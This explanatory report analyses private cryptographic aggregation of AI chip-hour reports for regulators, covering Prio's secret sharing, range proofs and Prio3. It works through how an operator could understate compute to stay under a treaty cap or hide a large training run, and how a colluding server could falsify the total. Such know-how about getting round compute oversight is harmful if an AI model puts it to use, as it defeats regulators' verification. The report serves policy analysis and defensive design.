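# Underreporting and False Inputs in Private Aggregation of Compute Use

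## How operators' compute reports can be summed in private

Private aggregation of compute use is a proposed way to tell a government how much work AI chips are doing in total, without revealing how much any one company's chips are doing. Operators, the companies that run the chips in data centers, would each enter a figure into a cryptographic protocol (a fixed exchange of messages between computers), which would reveal only the sum. The regulator is the body that receives the sum, which under a treaty would be the state or agency that verifies compliance.

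The protocol hides an operator's figure from both its rivals and the regulator, so an operator that wants to look smaller can enter a low number without anyone seeing it. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google sums data from phones in private. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI compute, so the case for using it on AI chips rests on reasoning from designs for other data.

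### What an operator would report

"Compute" here means the calculation that chips perform. The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. A finer unit is the single arithmetic operation, which AI laws usually write as FLOP, for floating-point operation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, describes two ways to estimate the number of operations. The "theoretical" estimate multiplies the chips' peak speed by the hours a customer had them and by an assumed utilisation rate. The "empirical" estimate uses measurements, such as the power a machine draws or readings from the counters inside each chip that record executed instructions.

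Chip-hours convert roughly into operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip-hour is about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Newer chips do more operations in an hour, so a total in chip-hours combines hours that represent different amounts of computation unless operators report each type of chip separately.

Most of this information already exists, since cloud companies bill by the hour. Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing data. But the data offers much less assurance about an operator that reports on itself, because the operator runs the billing system. A company that uses its own chips may not issue bills.

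### Reporting duties in late 2026

The main compute rules in the European Union and the United States do not require operators to report their total chip use over a period. The EU's AI Act counts compute by model and places its duties on the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that it will. The company must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request. According to the text of the act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, this documentation must include the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending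 law that took effect a few days earlier, postponed other parts of the act, but the changes listed in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* do not include the duties on compute.

The U.S. Commerce Department proposed a broader requirement in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies that train very large models or own very large chip clusters would report quarterly. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The executive order behind the rule called for each cluster's location and total computing power, which measures capacity rather than use. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when the policy tracker AGORA last copied it for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development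 of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the order as repealed.

Current US requirements are narrower. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some exporters must also report transactions, but these requirements don't produce a count of chip-hours.

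Lawmakers have shown more interest in electricity and water. California enacted seven data-center laws in September 2026 and now requires operators to disclose their use of both (Darth Sahara, *Калифорния обязала дата-центры раскрыть энергопотребление и расход воды*, 2026). Several bills pending in Congress would impose similar requirements nationally. One would cover facilities that demand at least 25 megawatts of power (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). Another would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, 2026).

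### Four operators and two servers

Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have read every company's answers and been legally required to keep them confidential. A private sum would protect the answers mathematically, so companies would not have to rely on officials to keep them secret. This protection matters most when the parties have little trust in each other. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" between states, in which the openness that would prove compliance with a treaty may also make a state less secure, or at least the state may believe it does.

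In an invented example, four operators, A to D, each owe a report for a month of 720 hours. Their chips are identical, and every chip ran for 600 of those hours.

| Operator | Chips | Hours each chip ran | True use (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 600 | 90 million |
| B | 75,000 | 600 | 45 million |
| C | 100,000 | 600 | 60 million |
| D | 50,000 | 600 | 30 million |
| Total | 375,000 | | 225 million |

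"True use" is the compute an operator's chips actually ran, and the "entered figure" is what the operator types into the protocol. The two match for all four operators here, although nothing so far requires them to.

The standard technique is additive secret sharing. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, a system for collecting statistics from phones, cars and other devices, build on it. Each operator splits its figure into random-looking numbers, the shares, and sends one to each of a few computers, the aggregation servers. With two servers, C draws its first share at random from all the whole numbers below some fixed limit. The second share is whatever brings the sum to 60 million. The arithmetic wraps round at the limit, as a car's odometer does when it runs out of digits, so that C can always find a second share, however large the first one is. With x for the figure and M for the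 limit:

second share = x − first share (mod M)

The limit has to exceed any total that could occur. These chips could run at most 375,000 × 720 = 270 million chip-hours in the month, so one billion is ample. (Prio uses a prime number as its limit, because its proofs need one. Plain addition does not.)

Suppose C draws 713,482,906. Its second share is then 346,517,094, because the two add up to 1,060,000,000, which wraps round to 60,000,000. The other operators do likewise:

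| Operator | Entered figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000,000 | 204,915,377 | 885,084,623 |
| B | 45,000,000 | 561,208,443 | 483,791,557 |
| C | 60,000,000 | 713,482,906 | 346,517,094 |
| D | 30,000,000 | 92,640,158 | 937,359,842 |
| Subtotal, wrapped at one billion | | 572,246,884 | 652,753,116 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the subtotal. Anyone can then add the two subtotals to get 1,225,000,000, which wraps round to the true total of 225,000,000.

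The share that C sent to server 1, 713,482,906, reveals nothing about C's figure. If the figure had been 10 million, the same first share would have gone with a second share of 296,517,094. Every other possible figure also matches exactly one second share, and C drew the first share without regard to its figure, so the first share does not make any figure more likely. Faster computers do not help, because there is no code to break. With more than two servers, the operator draws all but one of the shares at random, and the shares held by a group of servers reveal nothing about the figure if even one share is missing.

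The total itself reveals some information. D knows its own 30 million, so it learns that the others used 195 million between them. If A, B and D share their figures, they can subtract their combined 165 million from the total to get C's exact figure. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's definition of privacy allows for this. It requires that an attacker who controls any number of participants, and all the servers but one, learn nothing about the other participants beyond what the published result implies. They had in mind deployments with perhaps millions of participants, where the result usually reveals little about the others, but it reveals more when there are only four operators. Adding random noise to the total would obscure each contribution but make the total less accurate, and Prio does not add any by default.

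Operators' reports stay private as long as at least one server keeps its shares secret, but the total is correct only if every server follows the protocol. If server 2 subtracted 10 million from its subtotal, the published total would fall by 10 million and the operators' shares would still look normal. A natural arrangement would have the regulator run one server and a body that the operators trust run the other, or have each side of a treaty run one. The example assumes that both servers follow the protocol unless stated otherwise.

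Private sums can be computed fast enough for this use. When Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran Prio on five servers around the world to compute private sums, it was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy. In a separate test with a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, the servers took under 2 milliseconds on average to process each submission. Four operators submitting one number a month would add very little load. In Google's newer system, phones instead encrypt their data so that the server can add up the encrypted values and decrypt only the sum.

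### Commitments, proofs and signatures

Nothing so far connects an entered figure to what the chips did. The attempts to make that connection use a few standard cryptographic tools.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden number, so that its owner cannot change it later. C could attach a long random number to its 60,000,000 and run the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. C then publishes the string. If an inspector later asks, C reveals the figure and the random number, and the inspector recomputes the string to check that it matches. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a different figure that produces the same string. The random number keeps rivals from guessing the figure. C's chips cannot have run more than 72 million chip-hours in the month, so without the random number a rival could use an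 ordinary computer to hash every whole number up to 72 million and find the match in minutes. An operator can commit in the same way to a whole file, such as a month's log of every chip.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden number satisfies a stated rule, such as lying between zero and some maximum, without revealing anything else about the number. When the hidden number is the figure an operator entered, the proof is called a "validity proof" here. Prio's version works directly on shares. The participant sends each server a piece of the proof along with its share of the data, and the servers compare a few hundred bytes to decide whether to accept. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh require that, when all the servers are honest, an honest participant's data always passes and data that breaks the rule fails with overwhelming probability, however much computing power the cheater has. For the proof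 to be zero-knowledge, a simulator that has never seen the number must be able to produce messages just like the ones that dishonest servers would see. Since the messages can be produced without knowing the number, they cannot reveal it. This protection needs only one honest server.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer combines a private key with the message, and anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check the result. If C changes one digit in a signed reading, the check fails. In attestation, Gascón and Raykova explain, secure hardware computes a fingerprint of the exact software running inside it and backs that fingerprint cryptographically, so an outsider can tell whether the expected program is running. A chip could similarly sign a count of its own working hours. The signature would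 prove that the count came from whoever holds the chip's key, so it would be worth little if the operator could get the key.

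## Why a secure protocol accepts a false figure

Cryptographers judge a private-sum protocol by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement that is safe by definition. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) describes this ideal world as one in which each party gives its number to a perfectly trustworthy agent, who computes the agreed result and sends it back. In the real world, the parties run the protocol among themselves, and it counts as secure if they are as safe as they would be with the agent. For compute reports, the agent would add up one number from each operator, announce the total and reveal nothing else.

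The protocol is "as safe" as the trusted adder if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't also achieve against the adder. Suppose a flaw let server 1 read C's figure. The protocol would fail this test, because in the ideal world only the adder sees that figure. Now suppose instead that C enters 20 million chip-hours when its chips ran 60 million. The protocol passes, because C could give the adder the same false figure, and the adder, who knows only what the operators submit, would announce the same wrong total.

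The definition guarantees that the total equals the sum of the entered figures, whether or not they match true use. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) point out that traditional definitions of multiparty computation (joint calculation on private data) typically do not specify how the parties choose their inputs. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, consider the choice of inputs a more serious problem than getting parties to take part at all, because a party can run every step correctly on an arbitrary input.

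A false entry is therefore different from a departure from the protocol, such as sending inconsistent messages or quitting halfway. Cryptographers have good defences against departures. In the standard construction that Halpern and Teague build on, zero-knowledge proofs force each party to send only messages that follow from the input it claims to have. These proofs would work equally well whether C claimed 20 million or 60 million. In the two-server sum, C has little room to depart from the protocol anyway, because any two numbers it sends below the limit add up to a figure that counts as its entry.

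Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if dishonest participants can affect the result only by misreporting their data, so a robust system can still accept false figures. Their system, Prio, can reject a reported car speed of 100,000 km/h when the permitted range ends at 200, but it accepts a report of 80 from a car travelling at 120 because 80 is within the range.

### C enters 20 million instead of 60 million

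In the example with four operators, C can tell this lie by changing one number. It draws the same first share as before and computes the second share from the false figure.

| | C enters its true use | C understates |
|---|---|---|
| C's entered figure | 60,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| C's share for server 1 | 713,482,906 | 713,482,906 |
| C's share for server 2 | 346,517,094 | 306,517,094 |
| Server 1's subtotal | 572,246,884 | 572,246,884 |
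| Server 2's subtotal | 652,753,116 | 612,753,116 |
| Published total | 225,000,000 | 185,000,000 |

Only server 2's share changes, and like any single share it reveals nothing about the figure. The published total doesn't look suspicious either. A regulator that knew there were 375,000 chips would conclude that they were busy 69% of the time, which could be normal for a month, when they were actually busy 83% of the time.

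If A, B and D pooled their figures to work out C's, they would get 20 million. They would have broken C's privacy without learning its true use. A commitment doesn't help on its own, because C can commit to 20 million and later reveal the same figure.

In general, with every server following the protocol and the total below the limit:

published total = true total + sum of each operator's (entered figure − true use)

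C's lie lowers the total by 40 million. If B had overstated its figure by 40 million in the same month, the errors would have cancelled, so an accurate total does not prove that the entries were accurate.

### Six kinds of false input

An entered figure can be wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss another. In these invented cases, C's true use is always 60 million chip-hours and the other operators are honest.

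| Kind of false input | What C does | Published total (true total: 225 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed or negative figure | Enters 970,000,000, which the wrap-round at one billion turns into −30 million | 135 million |
| Plausible low figure | Has records that show 60 million and enters 20 million | 185 million |
| Omitted chips or hours | Leaves out a hall of 40,000 chips and reports the other 60,000 correctly, as 36 million | 201 million |
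| Reused or misdated readings | Submits the readings of a quiet month, when its chips ran for 300 hours each, as 30 million | 195 million |
| Use under the wrong heading | Reports 25 million hours of training as hours spent running finished models | 225 million, with the training total 25 million too low |
| Honest error | Enters the figure in thousands, as 60,000 | 165.06 million |

The malformed figure is the only one in the table that is obviously impossible, and validity proofs are the usual defense against it. All the others lie between zero and 72 million chip-hours, the most that C's chips could have run in the month.

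If C enters a plausible low figure, it still has a record somewhere that contradicts the entry, but if it omits some of its chips, it may have no such record. Every reading C used is genuine and the readings add up to the entered figure, so an inspector who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The entry is false because it implies that the readings cover all of C's chips.

Misdated readings are also genuine, but they come from another period. C might use them to move hours out of a month in which it would otherwise exceed a limit, and the errors could cancel out over a full year. Reporting use under the wrong heading matters only if the regulator collects more than one total, for example one for training and one for running finished models, or one for each type of chip.

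Honest error differs from the other five forms in intent. A mistake can take any of those forms, and the servers process it the same way as a lie. But an operator that has made a mistake will usually want to find and correct it.

### Why an operator would enter less

The simplest reason to underreport is a cap. Suppose a treaty limited the monthly total to 200 million chip-hours. The true total of 225 million would exceed the limit, but C's false entry alone would bring the published total below it. C would keep all the work it did with the 40 million chip-hours it left out, while everyone who relied on the treaty would share the harm from the breach. A threshold for single operators would have a similar effect. The servers could privately test whether any operator had used more than, say, 50 million chip-hours and reveal only yes or no. C's true figure of 60 million would trigger extra duties,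 which C would avoid by reporting 20 million.

An operator may also want to hide one large training run. H100s running at 40% of their peak perform about 5.6 × 10^25 operations in 40 million chip-hours. That is more than five times the threshold at which a developer must notify the European Commission about a model, and over half the threshold in the 2024 US proposal. C could fit a run of that size entirely into the hours it left out.

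Commercial secrecy is a weaker motive for misreporting under a private sum, because the protocol is designed to protect each figure. But with four operators, the motive doesn't disappear. Rivals can watch the total even if they don't pool their figures, and if the other three operators' use is known to be steady, a jump reveals that C has started something big. An operator worried about this can protect itself by entering a false figure.

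### Lying and then correcting the total

One argument is that operators would be honest out of self-interest. C might want an accurate total, for instance to work out its market share, and a false entry would make the total wrong for C too.

*Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) studies this kind of situation. Several parties each hold one input to a function. Each declares an input, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre, which computes the function and announces the result to all of them. Every party wants above all to know the correct result, and secondarily wants the others not to know it. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare the parties to biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would prefer to be the sole author.

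A party's strategy in this model consists of what it declares and how it uses its true input to interpret the announced result. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a function non-cooperatively computable if telling the truth and believing the announcement is a best response when everyone else does the same. For this to hold, any other strategy must either leave the party with a wrong answer for some combination of the others' inputs or fail to mislead anyone.

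Parity is an example of a function that fails to discourage false inputs. Each party holds a 0 or a 1, and the result is 1 if the number of ones is even. A single false input always reverses the result, so the liar can reverse it back and learn the truth while everyone else gets the wrong answer. A majority vote does discourage lying, because a false vote only sometimes changes the outcome and the liar generally can't tell whether it has. A party that lies therefore risks not learning the true result.

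For functions of zeros and ones, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium exactly when the function is neither "reversible" nor "dominated". A function is reversible if some party can always flip the result by changing its input, as with parity. It is dominated if some party has an input that fixes the result whatever the others hold, but a different input from that party could change it. "Does anyone hold a 1?" is dominated because a party with a 1 knows the answer is yes. That party can declare 0 and still know the right answer, while the others are misled if none of them has a 1.

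The theorem does not cover sums of large numbers, but the reasoning about parity carries over. If the other operators are honest, C can always compute:

true total = published total − entered figure + true use

In the example, that is 185 − 20 + 60 = 225 million. C adds back the 40 million it left out and is the only one who knows the true total. The correction works for any figure C might enter, so C loses no knowledge by lying, and it will lie if it prefers the others to be misinformed. A regulator could ask for a different statistic, such as the second-highest of the four figures, but would not learn from it how much compute everyone had used. Shoham and Tennenholtz report that, with suitably extended definitions and independent inputs, a ranked value such as the second-highest passes the test, while the highest and the lowest fail.

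The result depends on assumptions that may not fit compute reporting. C must be able to see the total. If only the regulator saw it, C could not correct it, but C would also have no use for an accurate total. The other operators must also be honest. If A entered 60 million instead of 90 million, the published total would fall to 155 million, C's correction would give 195 million, and nobody would know that the true total was 225 million. The argument shows that honesty by everyone is unstable, since any one operator can lie and still work out the true total if the others are honest.

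The preferences are the least realistic part of the model. An operator under a cap probably cares more about what the regulator will do than about which rivals know the total. McGrew, Porter and Shoham added two wishes to the model, to hide one's own input and to learn the inputs of others, and analysed all 24 possible rankings of the four. Hiding one's input is closer to an operator's situation, but all four wishes still concern who knows what. No such model is needed to explain why an operator that wants a low total on record would lie. The result matters because it shows that valuing good statistics is not enough to make operators honest.

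### Payments, penalties and repeated reports

Shoham and Tennenholtz also let the centre pay the parties, with payments that depend on what everyone declares. If the parties' inputs are independent of one another, these payments cannot make the parties declare truthfully when the function is reversible, and the same argument applies to the sum. If C's true use is independent of the other operators' use, the average payment for entering 20 million is the same whether C's chips ran 20 million chip-hours or 60 million. If one figure earns a higher average payment than the rest, C enters it whatever its true use, and then corrects the total for itself. If all figures earn the same, C enters a false one because it wants to mislead the others.

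Payments can encourage truthful entries when the inputs are correlated. Operators' use might well rise and fall together, since they serve the same demand. C could then predict the others' likely entries from its own true use, and the centre could offer C a bet on those entries that is worth taking only if C's own entry is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that such bets can support truth-telling for every function of zeros and ones, at an average cost as small as the centre likes.

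The cost is so small because operators in the model care about misleading the others only to break ties, so a tiny payment outweighs it. An operator that hides a valuable training run gains far more, so the bets would have to be large enough to match that gain. The centre would also need to know how the operators' use is correlated, which would be hard to estimate with four operators whose figures nobody sees. The servers would also have to settle the bets without revealing the entries.

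Kong and colleagues designed a related scheme for hospitals that sell their opinions on medical images when nobody knows the right diagnosis. Two hospitals label the same set of images inside a secure computation. Each earns money when their labels agree on the same image and loses money when their labels agree across different images, so a hospital that calls every image benign earns nothing. Under the scheme's assumptions, honest labels bring the highest expected payment. The scheme requires overlapping data, which operators lack, because A has no readings from C's chips to compare with C's. It is also weak against coordinated lies, because two hospitals that both swapped "benign" and "malignant" throughout would agree as often as honest ones.

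Unlike these payments, a fine for false reporting depends on C's true use as well as C's entry. It can therefore make lying unprofitable, but only if someone might discover the true use, for example in an audit.

Repeated reporting may not deter cheating if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody has to fear retaliation after it. Halpern and Teague examine a case of this in a protocol where parties send each other pieces of a secret over several rounds. Each party wants the secret and would prefer the others not to get it, so nobody gains by sending anything in a known last round. The round before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so nobody sends anything at all. Halpern and Teague solve this by using chance to decide when the protocol ends. In a simple version with three parties, coin tosses decide who should send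 a piece in each round. A party that holds its piece back has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the secret alone. Otherwise the others notice the missing piece and stop, and nobody gets the secret.

That remedy works because the other parties can see that a piece is missing. But when C enters 20 million, the other operators can't tell from a total of 185 million that anyone lied, or who did, so they have nobody to retaliate against. C can also keep its lie steady by entering a third of its true use every month, so that the total rises and falls naturally and never jumps suddenly. Halpern and Teague extend their method from secrets to general computations, but only for functions on which the parties would already tell the truth to a trusted centre, so replacing the trusted adder with cryptography gives C no new reason to be honest.

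### LIBOR

The best-known case of institutions misreporting figures used in an aggregate involves LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, which for decades set the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The compilers dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest.

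In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million over false submissions. Of this, £59.5 million went to Britain's Financial Services Authority, $200 million to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and $160 million to the US Justice Department. The authorities found that traders had asked the staff who made the submissions to move them up or down to suit the traders' positions, and that during the financial crisis managers had the staff submit lower rates because they feared high ones would make Barclays look weak. UBS settled for about $1.5 billion in December 2012, and Deutsche Bank for $2.5 billion in April 2015.

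The case shows that large, regulated companies will enter false figures when a small change in a number is worth money to them, and that they may do so for years. Unlike compute reports, each bank's submission was published under its name. Publication gave the banks one of their motives for lying, which was to look strong, but it also made false figures easier to detect. In 2008, four years before the first fine, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the submissions with the cost of insuring the banks' debts and reported that several submissions looked too low. A private sum would remove the motive to look strong, but it would also make that comparison impossible.

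One bank had less influence on LIBOR than C has on a sum, because the compilers discarded extreme answers. A single very low submission could shift the average only slightly, whereas every chip-hour C leaves out lowers the total by one. But compute reporting has the advantage that the number of hours a chip ran is a matter of fact, provided the rules define when a chip counts as running. LIBOR banks answered a hypothetical question about the rates at which they could borrow. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

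### The Boston wage-gap study

The closest evidence on inputs that really were hidden comes from a study of pay in Boston. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city and local employers, wanted to compare the pay of men and women across companies that would not reveal their payrolls. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev et al., 2016) describes the system built for the council at Boston University, a two-server private sum. Each employer's web browser disguises every figure by adding a random number. The university holds the disguised figures, and only the council can read the random numbers.

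About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. Lapets and colleagues state that the council has to trust employers to submit valid data, that incorrect data from a single employer makes the result worthless, and that the privacy of the method makes errors harder to detect after collection. They list human errors in using the application among the practical difficulties of both rounds, but do not say how many there were or how large they were.

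The only protections against errors were warnings on the web page about suspicious entries and the option to submit again. *PETs in Practice*, a case study for the Open Data Institute by Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), describes resubmission as a guardrail for checking inputs. An employer can replace its figures during a session, which typically lasts two weeks, but this helps only if the employer notices a mistake and wants to correct it.

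The one error with published details comes from a sister project in 2018, in which nine companies used a version of the system to add up their spending with local minority-owned businesses. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that one company's figure exceeded the system's upper limit of 2^32 − 1, about 4.29 billion. The team raised the limit mid-session by rebuilding all the shares, and learned only that this company's figure was above the old limit. The problem came to light because the figure was too large for the system, whereas a figure ten times too small would have caused no error message.

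The Boston system resembles a private sum of compute in its cryptography more than in its incentives. Employers joined voluntarily and had little to gain from a false entry, so the study provides evidence about honest error but little about deliberate understatement. The study was also larger, covering 166,705 employees at 114 companies in its 2017 round, while C alone accounts for more than a quarter of the compute in the four-operator example.

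Some of the employers did not fully trust the cryptography. Lapets and colleagues report that these employers asked the university and the council to sign non-disclosure agreements, even though the disguised data held no meaningful information. An operator with similar doubts might protect itself by entering a false figure.

Massachusetts employers have since used the technology to comply with a state law on wage reporting, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*. This is closer to a compute regulator's situation because a company that would have stayed out of the voluntary study now has to submit something. The secure sum alone cannot show whether the company's figures match its payroll.

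## Proofs that a hidden figure is in the permitted range

The two-server sum wraps round at one billion, so an entry of 960,000,000 has the same effect as an entry of minus 40 million. If C enters it, the total falls by more than C's own use:

165 million (A, B and D) − 40 million (C's entry) = 125 million

This total omits C's 60 million chip-hours and another 40 million that the other operators ran and reported honestly. The servers can't detect this, because each still receives only one random-looking share. An entry of 835,000,000 would reduce the total to zero.

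An out-of-range figure can also inflate the total. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of an app developer who wants an app to look popular and submits a huge number where the system expects a 0 or a 1. Their system, Prio, uses a validity proof to stop out-of-range figures that would raise or lower the total.

### The range as a set of equations

Prio replaces the limit of one billion with a large prime number, p, because its proof requires that a product be zero only if one of its factors is zero. This is true when arithmetic wraps round at a prime, but not when it wraps round at one billion. For example, 212,890,625 × 212,890,624 is an exact multiple of one billion, so it wraps round to zero although neither factor is zero.

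C's maximum of 72 million chip-hours fits in 27 binary digits, or bits, which can express anything from 0 to 134,217,727. C writes its figure x as 27 bits, b0 to b26, and splits each bit into shares along with the figure itself. For 60,000,000 the bits, from highest to lowest, are 011100100111000011100000000. The figure is in range if two kinds of equation hold:

x = b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + … + 2^26·b26

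b × (b − 1) = 0, for each of the 27 bits

The second equation is true only if b is 0 or 1. A negative entry counts as a number just below p, which is too large to write in 27 bits. C could try to cheat by using −40,000,000 for the lowest bit and zeros for the rest. The first equation would then hold, but the second would give 40,000,000 × 40,000,001 for the lowest bit, which isn't zero.

The servers can check the first equation on their shares, because it involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Each server computes and publishes its share of x minus the weighted bits, and the two results should add up to zero. The second equation is harder because it multiplies one hidden number by another. If the servers hold shares s and t of a bit, the square of the bit is s² + 2st + t², and neither server can compute the middle term alone. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh write M for the number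 of such multiplications. C's report contains one for each bit, so M = 27.

### Checking 27 products at one random point

C knows its own bits, so it can do the multiplications itself and send the servers shares of the answers. The servers need to check these answers, because a dishonest C would send shares of zero every time. Prio lets them check all the answers together by encoding them in polynomials, which are expressions such as 5 − 2t or 20 − 18t + 4t².

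C numbers the multiplications from 1 to 27. It finds a polynomial f whose value at t is the left-hand factor of multiplication t (the bit), and a polynomial g whose value at t is the right-hand factor (the bit minus one). It also picks f(0) and g(0) at random, which helps to hide the bits. Each polynomial now has to pass through 28 points, so its degree, the highest power of t in it, is at most 27. C then multiplies the two:

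h(t) = f(t) × g(t)

The degree of h is at most 54, and h(1) through h(27) are the results of the 27 multiplications. C sends each server a share of f(0), g(0) and every coefficient of h.

Each server can compute its own shares of f and g from the shares of the bits it already holds, because fitting a polynomial through given points takes only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. C therefore cannot choose f and g separately from the bits it shared. Of the three polynomials, only h comes from C, so the servers check that h(1) to h(27) are all zero and that h is the product of f and g.

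A dishonest C can pass either test but not both. Suppose there is one bit (M = 1) and C enters 3 for it. The factors are then 3 and 2, whose product is 6. If C picks f(0) = 5 and g(0) = 4, the polynomials are f(t) = 5 − 2t and g(t) = 4 − 2t, and their true product is 20 − 18t + 4t², which equals 6 at t = 1. C needs a zero there, so it sends h(t) = 20 − 24t + 4t². This false h differs from the true product by 6t, which is zero only at t = 0, so the servers catch C if they compare the two at almost any point.

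The servers choose that point, r, at random from all p possible values, after C has sent everything. They check that

r × (f(r) × g(r) − h(r)) = 0

If h is false, the left-hand side is a non-zero polynomial in r of degree at most 2M + 1, and such a polynomial is zero at no more than 2M + 1 points. Writing |F| for the number of possible values, which here is p:

chance that a false h passes ≤ (2M + 1) / |F|

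With M = 27 and a prime close to 2^64, the chance is at most 55/2^64, or about 3 in 10^18. More computing power does not help C, because C has to commit before anyone draws r.

One multiplication is left, since the servers hold f(r) and r × g(r) only as shares. Prio borrows a method from the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It uses up three numbers a, b and c, also split into shares, where a and b are random and c = a × b. The servers publish two differences:

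d = f(r) − a

e = r × g(r) − b

Since a and b are random, d and e reveal nothing about the values they came from. The desired product equals de + db + ea + c. Because d and e are now public, each server can compute its share of this sum on its own.

Servers normally need a resource-intensive protocol to produce a, b and c. In Prio, C supplies them, which saves the servers that work but gives C another chance to cheat. If C sends a c that is not a × b, the test result shifts by a constant. The test includes the extra factor r because, without it, C could make h differ from the true product by a constant and use the shift to cancel the difference. Multiplying by r makes the difference vary from point to point, so a constant can cancel it at most at a few points.

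If the results add up to zero, the servers add their shares of x to their subtotals. They learn only that the figure is between 0 and 134,217,727.

### What C can still enter

With this check, C cannot enter a number below zero. If the other operators are honest, the total is at least 165 million chip-hours. C can still hide its own 60 million, but it can no longer hide anyone else's use. The same limit applies to every operator, so the published total is never lower than the combined true use of the honest ones, though it could still be zero if all four lied.

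C's entry of 20 million still passes because it can be written as 27 bits, each 0 or 1, and C can prove this without cheating. The other false inputs within the range pass for the same reason.

The servers also need a rule for reports that fail. In a survey of a million phones, they can drop a faulty report. If they dropped C's report, the total would be 165 million, the same as if C had entered zero, so C could hide all its use by sending a broken proof. To stop an attacker from isolating one client's value, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that the servers keep a list of registered clients and publish nothing until enough of them have sent valid, signed reports. Here, the servers would have to wait for all four operators' reports to prevent C's evasion. One operator could then block the total, but the servers would know which one, and the regulator could penalise it.

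### Prio3 and the cost of a check

The check had to require little computation because Prio was designed for millions of clients. In the 2017 test, Prio ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while a system using older zero-knowledge proofs ran 267 times slower than that same baseline. The older proofs rely on exponentiations, which are slow operations on very large numbers, whereas Prio's client and servers mostly do ordinary multiplications. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, lists Apple, Google and Mozilla among the organisations that have deployed Prio.

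The current version is Prio3. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies it in enough detail for independent programmers to build compatible systems. The specification is a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the body that sets internet standards, and revision 22 is dated 14 August 2026. The draft went to a ballot of the task force's steering group on 18 October, according to its public history (IETF, 2026). By 29 October, three members had voted "no objection", and the draft had not yet become an RFC, a finished internet specification. The RFC would be informational, so nobody would have to follow it.

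Prio3 makes two changes that matter for operators. The first is that it enforces the exact permitted maximum. Ordinary bits can only express ranges that end one below a power of two, such as 134,217,727. Prio3 gives the last bit a different weight, so that all the weights add up to the maximum. For a maximum of 72 million, the first 26 weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 33,554,432, and the last is 4,891,137. C still needs only 27 bits, and they cannot express anything above 72 million.

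Prio3 also uses a simpler test. The right-hand factor is always the left-hand factor minus one, so Prio3 needs only f, and h is f² − f. The servers can reveal f(r) and h(r) openly, without needing a, b and c, because the random f(0) masks f(r). The draft forbids r from being one of the points that encode the bits, because f(r) would then reveal a bit.

By the formulas in the draft, C's monthly report would take 728 bytes for one server and 32 bytes for the other, before encryption. To check the report, each server would send 24 bytes to the other.

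### A server that works with C

The bound of 3 in 10^18 holds only if every server is honest. If server 2 secretly tells C the value of r in advance, C can build a false h that matches the true product at r, and the entry of minus 40 million passes. Prio3 derives its random point from a secret key that the servers share, and Barnes and colleagues warn that a client who learns the key may be able to create an invalid report that the servers accept.

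An easier way for Server 2 to help C is to subtract 100 million from its own subtotal. Barnes and colleagues say their protocols cannot detect this. A dishonest server can also make an honest operator's valid report fail by sending a wrong value during the test.

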